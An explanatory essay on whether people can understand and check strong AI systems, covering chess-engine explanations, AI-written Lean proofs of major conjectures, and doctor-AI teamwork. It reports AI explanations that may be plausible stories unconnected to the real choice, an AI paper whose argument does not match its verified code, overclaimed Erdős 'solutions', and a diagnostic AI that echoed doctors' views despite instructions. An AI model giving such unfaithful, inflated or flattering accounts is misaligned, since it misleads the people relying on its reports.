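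Press and Golubev tested whether language models' explanations of Stockfish's choices hold in new positions. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and a weaker move lost it. For each one, Stockfish generated positions that could follow from either move. They showed a language model four of each and asked it to propose motifs, features present after the good move and absent after the weaker one. The model wrote each motif as a short piece of code, so a computer could check it on positions the model hadn't been shown.

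In some of the new positions, which were harder to judge, the player had made the good move but later lost the advantage through a mistake. These positions still look much like the favourable ones, so they expose superficial explanations. One motif, for example, was that Black has a pawn on d6. The pawn was there in the examples that followed the good move and absent in those that followed the weaker one, but it was also there after White had lost the advantage, so it couldn't be why White stood better.

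A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the favourable positions, the unfavourable positions and the difficult cases. When the researchers simply asked eight language models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 3.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 17.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A rule that answered true or false at random would be right about half the time in each group, and its lowest accuracy would average about 35%. The models did worse because their motifs tended to stay true in all the difficult cases. One of Fable 5's motifs, that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5, scored zero.

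Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first has the language model build a collection of general motifs. The model proposes a motif, and a program checks it against 200,000 positions that Stockfish has evaluated. For example, the player was ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program keeps a motif if it is more common in winning positions and doesn't overlap too much with a better one. To explain a particular move, BinProp then picks motifs that are generally useful and fit the position.

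This raised the scores of all eight models, to between 17.4% and 29.6%. Fable 5 went from last place to first. The scores are still low, partly because the test is strict. Picking the best motif from any of the eight models' selections, with the answers already known, gave 66%, so better explanations often existed but the method didn't identify them.

Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from BinProp with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, or no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. A player's opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, and it doesn't show whether reading the explanation helped anyone choose better moves.

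### The real reason or a plausible story

A language model that explains Stockfish's move didn't choose the move and produces its explanation afterward. Press and Golubev say their score measures whether the ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether they match the engine's internal reasoning.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a single system that plays chess and explains its moves. It connects a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on AlphaZero's methods. The language model first learned to use Leela's activations to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. It then learned the format of an explanation from 15,000 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model. Finally, it trained repeatedly on improved versions of its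 own explanations. It improved each explanation by analysing the positions after several candidate moves and combining the results into an account of why one move was better than the others.

After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 and close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on the chess website Lichess. A stronger player is more likely to explain a move correctly because the move is less likely to be a mistake. QUEEN also predicts the moves that will follow, which a reader can check with a chess engine.

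But Bhaskar and colleagues measured the explanations' accuracy by playing strength and their substantiation by success in tactical puzzles, and had another language model rate their coherence. An explanation could do well on all three without describing what led to the move. Leela's network plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, so QUEEN could in principle take the move from Leela's activations and write an explanation to fit it. One way to test this would be to change the reasons in the text before QUEEN gives its move. If it usually gave the same move anyway, the reasons had little to do with the choice.

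Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, ran a related test on language models that chose and explained their own moves in 200 endgame puzzles. She measured how easily the chosen move could be recovered from the explanation. It was easy to recover from the full text, but much harder once she removed explicit hints about the move. After the strictest removal, the move was only slightly easier to recover with the explanation than from the board alone. Familiar endgame themes sometimes made the model's move easier to identify but no more likely to be correct. The explanations mostly revealed the move by naming it, and contained little reasoning from which a reader could have worked it out.

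The real reason for a chess engine's move also needs careful definition. AlphaZero literally plays a move because its search gave that move the best numbers. Schut and colleagues note that many conceptual explanations may fit the same preference, so an explanation in words can be true of chess without accurately describing what happened in the network.

For a player who wants to improve, an explanation's being true of chess matters more than its being true of AlphaZero's network. The claim that the bishop goes to g5 to lure a pawn to h6 passes a simple check, because White is better with the pawn on h6 and lost without it there. That would hold even if nothing in the network corresponded to "luring a pawn". Someone who wants to predict AlphaZero's choices in unfamiliar positions also needs to know whether the network uses the idea. One way to test this would be to weaken the activations that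 seem to represent it and see whether AlphaZero changes its move.

An accurate account of the network might also be hard for people to follow. McGrath and colleagues noted in the 2021 preprint of their study that if strong networks used concepts with no resemblance to ours, people would have a limited ability to understand faithful explanations. Explanations in familiar terms are easier to follow but may leave out whatever is new. Most of the collections BinProp built include being ahead in material and having two bishops against one, which chess players have long valued. In the puzzle with the bishop move, the material count would favour Black, since White has just given up a queen.

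## When an answer can be checked but not understood

Chess players can't prove that AlphaZero's best move is right, so they rely on its record and on the lines they can test themselves. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof completely, because computers can now verify that every step follows from the axioms. Checking a proof used to require a person to work through it, and that person learned something about why the theorem was true. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that computers have verified but nobody has read.

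### Knowing that and knowing why

The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof goes step by step. The rule holds for $n = 1$, and if it holds for some $n$, adding the next odd number gives $n^2 + 2n + 1 = (n+1)^2$, so it also holds for $n + 1$. A student can follow every line and still not understand why the sum is a square.

Another proof starts with a square of dots and adds a row and a column along two of its sides. This always takes the next odd number of dots and makes the next larger square. A student who has seen this can try the same thing with a cube. Starting from one small cube, adding layers to three faces takes 7, then 19, then 37 more, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must be 4³, or 64. The two proofs make the original rule equally certain, but the second gives the student an idea to try on other problems.

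William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the important question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that asking only how they prove theorems misses most of their work. He listed several ways to think about a derivative, including as the slope of a curve, as a speed and as the best straight-line approximation. A formal definition covers them all, but a person who knows only the definition can do much less with derivatives.

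Thurston had seen a field lose people when he proved theorems faster than others could understand them. Early in his career he quickly proved many results about foliations, which split a space into layers. His papers assumed a background that few readers had, and within a few years people were leaving the subject because they thought he would soon leave little to prove, though he believed there was still plenty to do. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and many people joined in.

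His example of a computer proof was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which this map would have to contain. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that the map could be shrunk to a smaller one, and that any colouring of the smaller map with four colours could be turned into one for the original. Since every smaller map needs at most four colours, the original would too, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five.

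Thurston said the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Mathematicians wanted to understand why it was true. They did understand the proof's strategy, which people had devised, but there were too many cases to read. With some of the proofs from 2026, mathematicians also have to work out the strategy.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. Suppose someone defines a number $n$ as odd if $n = 2k + 1$ for some whole number $k$, and wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. The proof has to supply a whole number $m$ for which $n^2 = 2m + 1$. Since $(2k+1)^2 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1$, the kernel accepts $m = 2k^2 + 2k$. It would reject $m = 2k^2 + k$,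 even if the accompanying text were convincing.

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the one they intended.

The largest test of the method began on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks:

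- The formal statement is right. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists had vetted the wording.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual theory of sets.

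The criteria had appeared on a blog eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody had tailored them to his proof. Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

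Few theorems have been checked so thoroughly, yet Alpöge doesn't claim to understand all of it. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The joint statement looks forward to work that will explain the new ideas.

A correct computer-checked proof can even come with an explanation that doesn't match it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, along with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found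 two different proofs. Someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

### How long the unread proofs are

The size of a Lean file exaggerates how much there is to understand. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about equal distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, mainly because the argument relies on a deep earlier result that nobody had formalised.

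*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) gives Alpöge's estimate that a readable version of the Riemann proof would run past 250,000 pages. The proof is 17 million lines of code, so that would be 68 lines per page, about what fits on a page if the code is simply printed. A comparison with the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, gives a much lower figure. *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (Mehta) reports that the company Axiom turned the Stacks Project into some 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. At that rate, the Riemann proof would take roughly 8,000 pages. This estimate is crude, since different systems wrote the code. But much of the file may also be known mathematics that Mathlib lacked, and the new ideas could take far fewer than 250,000 pages.

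Writing a proof in Lean can also help people understand it. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had a proof so complicated that he wasn't sure it was correct, so he asked Lean users to check it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team, led by Johan Commelin, used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. But people wrote the Lean code themselves and had to decide what each step needed.

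They get less of this benefit when a machine writes the code. Anthropic reports that Claude agents spent eleven days formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. People contributed no mathematics, and the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Deleting the rest would shorten the list by less than 3%, so a more readable proof would need better ideas.

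### The results of 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. The following February, OpenAI attempted ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* says that at least five answers were probably correct and that experts rejected one the company had been confident about. Pagel counted 13 famous problems that people claimed to have solved in 2026 through the end of November, all with AI. People claimed to have solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI.

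The largest single release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed results on about 9% of them. Of the 372 problems, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

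About 42% of the results (some 156) had a complete formal proof in Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated one argument and that two other papers depended on the same construction. It also cites a company representative who said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

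Errors can spread further when new results depend on each other. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a problem descended from David Hilbert's list of 1900. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues described the manuscript. A formal proof that starts from the axioms removes this worry, but one that assumes a new result does not.

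On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles. The company gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so nobody else can check it or learn from it.

Many who tried to read the October papers got little out of them. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society who has examined several AI proofs, says in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) that the ideas in them are buried. The article adds that developers train the models to find answers,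 not to help people understand them.

Some ideas in AI proofs aren't new. According to Scientific American, experts who read a long OpenAI paper from August found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Without proper citations, a proof is harder to digest, because a reader who knows where an idea came from can start with the earlier, simpler paper.

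Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results that Alpöge obtained with AI. The first, presented in July after a weekend's work, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. If the formulas stretch volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then according to the conjecture, other polynomial formulas must undo them. Mathematicians understood the counterexample quickly and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way.

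Great progress on Hadamard matrices followed a month later. These are square grids of +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Williamson says there was no indication of how the progress had come about. A grid is easy to check by comparing its rows, but the comparison doesn't show how to build the next one.

### A strip without zeros

One result in the October release has had a human reading and some use elsewhere. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum $\zeta(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The points where it equals zero control how regularly the primes are spaced. Let $\psi(x)$ add up $\log p$ for every power of a prime $p$ that is no greater than $x$. For $x = 10$ the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 7.8. In general,

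$$\psi(x) = x - \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho} + \text{small terms}$$

where each $\rho$ is one of the zeros in question. The size of $x^{\rho}$ depends on the real part of $\rho$. If that is 1/2, the term grows like $\sqrt{x}$, and if it is close to 1, the term grows almost as fast as $x$ itself. All these zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they're all exactly 1/2.

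Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of this range, and that region narrowed further up. OpenAI's model produced a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the range. The proof also limits the error in the predicted number of primes up to $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For the approximately 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, the new limit on the error is around 10⁷⁰, while the full Riemann hypothesis would lower it to around 10⁴⁰.

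This wasn't one of the three-hour results. People edited the text to make it more readable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake in what the proof shows. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

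Two days after the release, the number theorist Frank Calegari published a short digest calling the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of various primes. According to the paper, its contribution is making two existing methods of comparison work together. This description gives a reader somewhere to start, but Calegari's verdict is about the theorem's importance and doesn't explain the method.

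The theorem was useful immediately. It also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where it rules out Siegel zeros. Number theorists had added conditions to many of their theorems because these hypothetical zeros close to 1 might exist. Leech and colleagues point to one follow-up paper and four other manuscripts in the same release that cite the result. But OpenAI's model produced those four manuscripts, so they show that the theorem was usable, not that any person had understood it.

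Alpöge's proof superseded the result 45 days later. It puts all the zeros of the same Dirichlet L-functions on the centre line, so the bound of 7/8 is now redundant. The sieve may still be valuable if it works on other problems, but finding out requires understanding how it works.

### Using a result without a theory

People can apply a mathematical result without understanding its proof. Mathematicians spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Pagel notes. Those theorems now hold outright, and the people who use them need only the statement of the hypothesis, not the 17 million lines of its proof. This is a counterexample to the view of David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, who writes in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that mathematics loses its value without understanding, because people can't apply what they can't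 explain.

Biologists have worked in a similar way with AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures in 2020. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts where the atoms end up from the sequence of amino acids. It was trained on structures that laboratories had already determined, and it compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, for example, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

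Researchers can use a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold to interpret an experiment or look for a place where a drug might bind. But AlphaFold predicts the final shape, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. It doesn't show the path the chain takes to that shape or the forces that guide it, so a biologist who wants to know why a protein sometimes misfolds has to find out another way.

The two cases differ in how far people can trust an unexplained answer. Laboratories have confirmed many of AlphaFold's predictions, but each new one could still be wrong, and a theory of folding would help researchers judge where to expect errors. A Lean certificate covers every case of the theorem, so understanding the proof doesn't make the theorem any more certain, but it does help mathematicians go further. Alpöge's proof doesn't cover all the wider families of L-functions, and to extend it, mathematicians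 need to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions.

### Digesting the output

Manderscheid expects mathematicians to spend more of their time on what the Fields medallist Terence Tao calls digestion, which means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and connecting it with the rest of mathematics. Manderscheid reports that many colleagues want doctoral students to digest and explain solutions as well as find them. Jon Keating of Oxford wonders whether mathematics will become like particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to understand a set of results. Some of this work has started. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof within two days, and OpenAI says it will fund workshops on major AI results.

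Formal proofs should make mathematical arguments easier to digest in one respect. Shortening a long argument normally risks breaking it, but with Lean a person can check each new version at once. They can also test whether a step needs an assumption by removing it and seeing whether the proof still compiles.

The opposing view is that machines will produce proofs much faster than people can digest them. If each of OpenAI's 372 problems takes two specialists three months, the total is 186 years of work for one person. Computing the same results one after another, at three hours each, would take about 46 days, and many can run at once. About a thousand people attended a Royal Society meeting on AI and mathematics in October, in person or online. If they shared the work equally, they'd finish in a little over two months, but most of the papers would be readable only to a few specialists. A release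 of this size every month would occupy more than 2,200 people full time.

Mathematicians have never digested every result, however. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reported in 2025 that specialists in one branch often struggle to understand even the summaries of papers in another, and that some research areas had fewer than a dozen people. A field can advance if its members digest the few results that contain the most useful ideas. Those results are hard to identify because a theorem's importance doesn't reliably show whether its proof contains a new method. Pagel thinks the Riemann proof almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, but says no one knows where.

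Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that the supply of readers isn't fixed either. Mathematicians left that subject when results came quickly and in a form they couldn't use, and they joined his next one when he explained it. Kra's complaint therefore matters as much as the number of papers. If AI systems learn to write clear proofs, the same number of people could understand far more of them. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

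A clear explanation can also make readers think they understand something when they don't, as some explanations of chess engines' moves do. Mathematicians can test their understanding on new problems, as the grandmasters did with new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. A group that claims to understand the Riemann proof could try, without Claude, to adapt the proof's method to an L-function it doesn't cover.

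## What experts add when they work beside a stronger machine

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to find out whether an AI's proof is valid, but doctors have no comparable way to check an AI's diagnosis. Usually the machine gives advice and the expert decides. This makes sense if the expert can catch enough of the machine's mistakes without rejecting too many of its good answers.

### Better than the person, or better than both

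People often do better with a machine's help than without it, which researchers call augmentation. Complementarity is a stricter standard, because the person and the machine together must do better than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which $L$ is the average loss from errors:

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{machine}})$$

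*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports large gains among 42 orthopaedic physicians who diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians' scores rose from 58.7% to 83.3%, and those of less experienced physicians from 42.2% to 68.8%. These figures alone can't show that physicians working with Claude did better than Claude would have done by itself. If Claude would have scored 90%, for example, the senior physicians would have done better to copy its answers.

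### When overriding the machine pays

Suppose a task has only two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The team gives the machine's answer unless the person overrides it. Each correct override turns a wrong answer into a right one, and each mistaken override does the opposite. If the machine is right in $M$ cases and the person overrides it $n$ times, with a share $q$ of those overrides correct, the number of right answers is

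$$T = M + nq - n(1-q) = M + n(2q - 1)$$

Overriding therefore helps only if $q$ is above one half. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the machine is right in 900 and the person alone in 800. If the person overrides the machine 150 times and is right in 60 of those cases and wrong in 90, the team gets 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

A weaker person can still improve on the machine by choosing carefully when to override it. Suppose those 60 cases are the only ones in which the person was right and the machine wrong. The machine must then have been right in 160 of their disagreements, since it was right in 100 more cases overall. The person was right in only 27% of the 220 disagreements, but chose when to override well enough to be right in 40% of the overrides. If the person had overridden the machine only in those 60 cases, the team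 would have reached 960 correct answers.

The threshold of one half assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, changing the machine's "no" to "yes" does more good than harm on average whenever the chance of a tumour is above 10%. The threshold also assumes only two possible answers. With more than two, the person and the machine can both be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. Overrides can then raise accuracy even if fewer than half are correct, as long as the correct ones outnumber those that replaced a right answer.

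Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the rule. They also collected data from seven sets of clinical decisions. The clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. From the published counts one can work out how often their overrides were right:

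| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
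| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In the other three tasks, the team did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

The clinicians in these failures would have done better by deferring more to the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians overrode it too often. In the bleeding task, clinicians who were wrong while the AI was right kept their answer 63% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer only 15% of the time. In the other three failures, clinicians also wrongly overrode the AI far more often than they wrongly gave in to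 it.

For an expert and a machine to do better together than either does alone, they must also make different mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove that combining two judgements by confidence can't beat the better judge when the two judges' errors are too strongly correlated. An expert who has learned from a machine may therefore become more skilled but less able to catch that machine's mistakes. A Go professional who has adopted KataGo's evaluation of a corner sequence, for example, is unlikely to notice if that evaluation is wrong.

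### Centaur chess

Chess players call a human and an engine playing as a team a centaur. Kasparov promoted the idea after he lost to Deep Blue, and in León in 1998 he played Veselin Topalov with both allowed to consult a computer. They drew the match 3–3, although Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The computers had apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

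The most famous result came from a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov, who wrote that human teams with computers beat the strongest machines playing alone. Two American amateurs won, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions. The result was evidence that people and machines can complement each other, but it came from one event, with engines far weaker than today's.

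Krakowski and colleagues examined whether good chess players are also good at centaur chess, in which players can consult engines during the game. They followed 112 people through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments between 2000 and 2017. Players had no help in conventional games. In engine games, they chose and tuned an engine beforehand, and the engine then made all the moves.

A rating advantage of 183 Elo points raised a player's chance of winning a conventional game by about 22 percentage points, but it made almost no difference in centaur or engine games. Draws were also more common in those formats, rising from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games, so there were fewer wins that any skill could explain.

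Some people were still consistently better than others at using engines. Players whose earlier centaur results were one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This ability was unrelated to their ordinary chess strength. Krakowski and colleagues found the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of the 12 had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six averaged 1994, a good club level.

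This shows that a different human skill mattered, but it doesn't show that the human's choices were better than the engine's. Both sides in a centaur game had an engine, so the better player might have overruled the engine's good moves less often. The researchers checked for differences in the engines' ratings and types, but what looked like human skill could still have come from a faster computer. They also had only 122 engine games, and their data end in 2017, just before neural networks made engines much stronger.

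Centaur play has lasted in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Some of the games Krakowski and colleagues studied came from a correspondence server. Players contribute mostly by deciding what the engine should examine. They pick openings that will keep the position complicated, leave the engine to analyse a promising line overnight, and compare the analyses of several engines where they differ.

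A person can also recognise some fortresses, positions in which the side with less material can hold a draw indefinitely. Engines have often shown a large advantage for the stronger side in these positions because they failed to detect that it couldn't make progress. A player who recognises the fortress can steer towards it to save a game, or avoid it when trying to win.

But this rarely changes the result now, since top correspondence players draw nearly all their games. If an engine would draw on its own, its human partner can improve the result only by leading the opposing player and engine into a mistake. The evidence that people still do this comes mostly from players' accounts of their own games. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 chess studies by Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), finds that there is still comparatively little research on collaboration between people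 and AI.

### What experiments found before current models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, the experiments found augmentation, with people using AI outperforming people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$). They did not find complementarity on average, because people using AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

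The result depended on which side was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

- In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.
- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

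Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also be that the person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems. Someone who is usually right can do well by taking the AI's advice when they feel unsure. It is harder for someone less accurate than the AI to decide well, because they have to notice when the AI is wrong and can't directly sense how uncertain the AI is.

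Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants had little chance to learn how to use either. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the analysis included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without this feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. The gain is uncertain (its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. But the idea is plausible, because people need to find out which of a machine's answers were wrong to learn which ones to distrust.

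The experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues are too early to show how people work with current AI, but there are newer examples of complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. Those who used both a language model and a standard optimisation program scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, a person with the program or a language model with the program, scored 0.484. This gain of about 10% comes from only three simulated problems.

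### Doctors with AI advice

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Later trials found clearer benefits for doctors. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own opinion first, and 75% for those using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that neither way of working with the AI proved better than the AI alone.

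The AI tended to agree with the doctor. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, when the AI answered second, its output included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently. A second opinion that copies the first adds little, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation.

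Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, ran a trial with a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in which 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors using it still scored below leading models working alone. Those using it averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI per case and left out many of its good recommendations.

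Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' original plans or the model's. This shows that the doctors had useful ideas the AI hadn't offered. But the scoring favours long lists, because it penalises omitted actions and ignores the cost of tests. A doctor would lose points for leaving out an expensive, marginally useful test.

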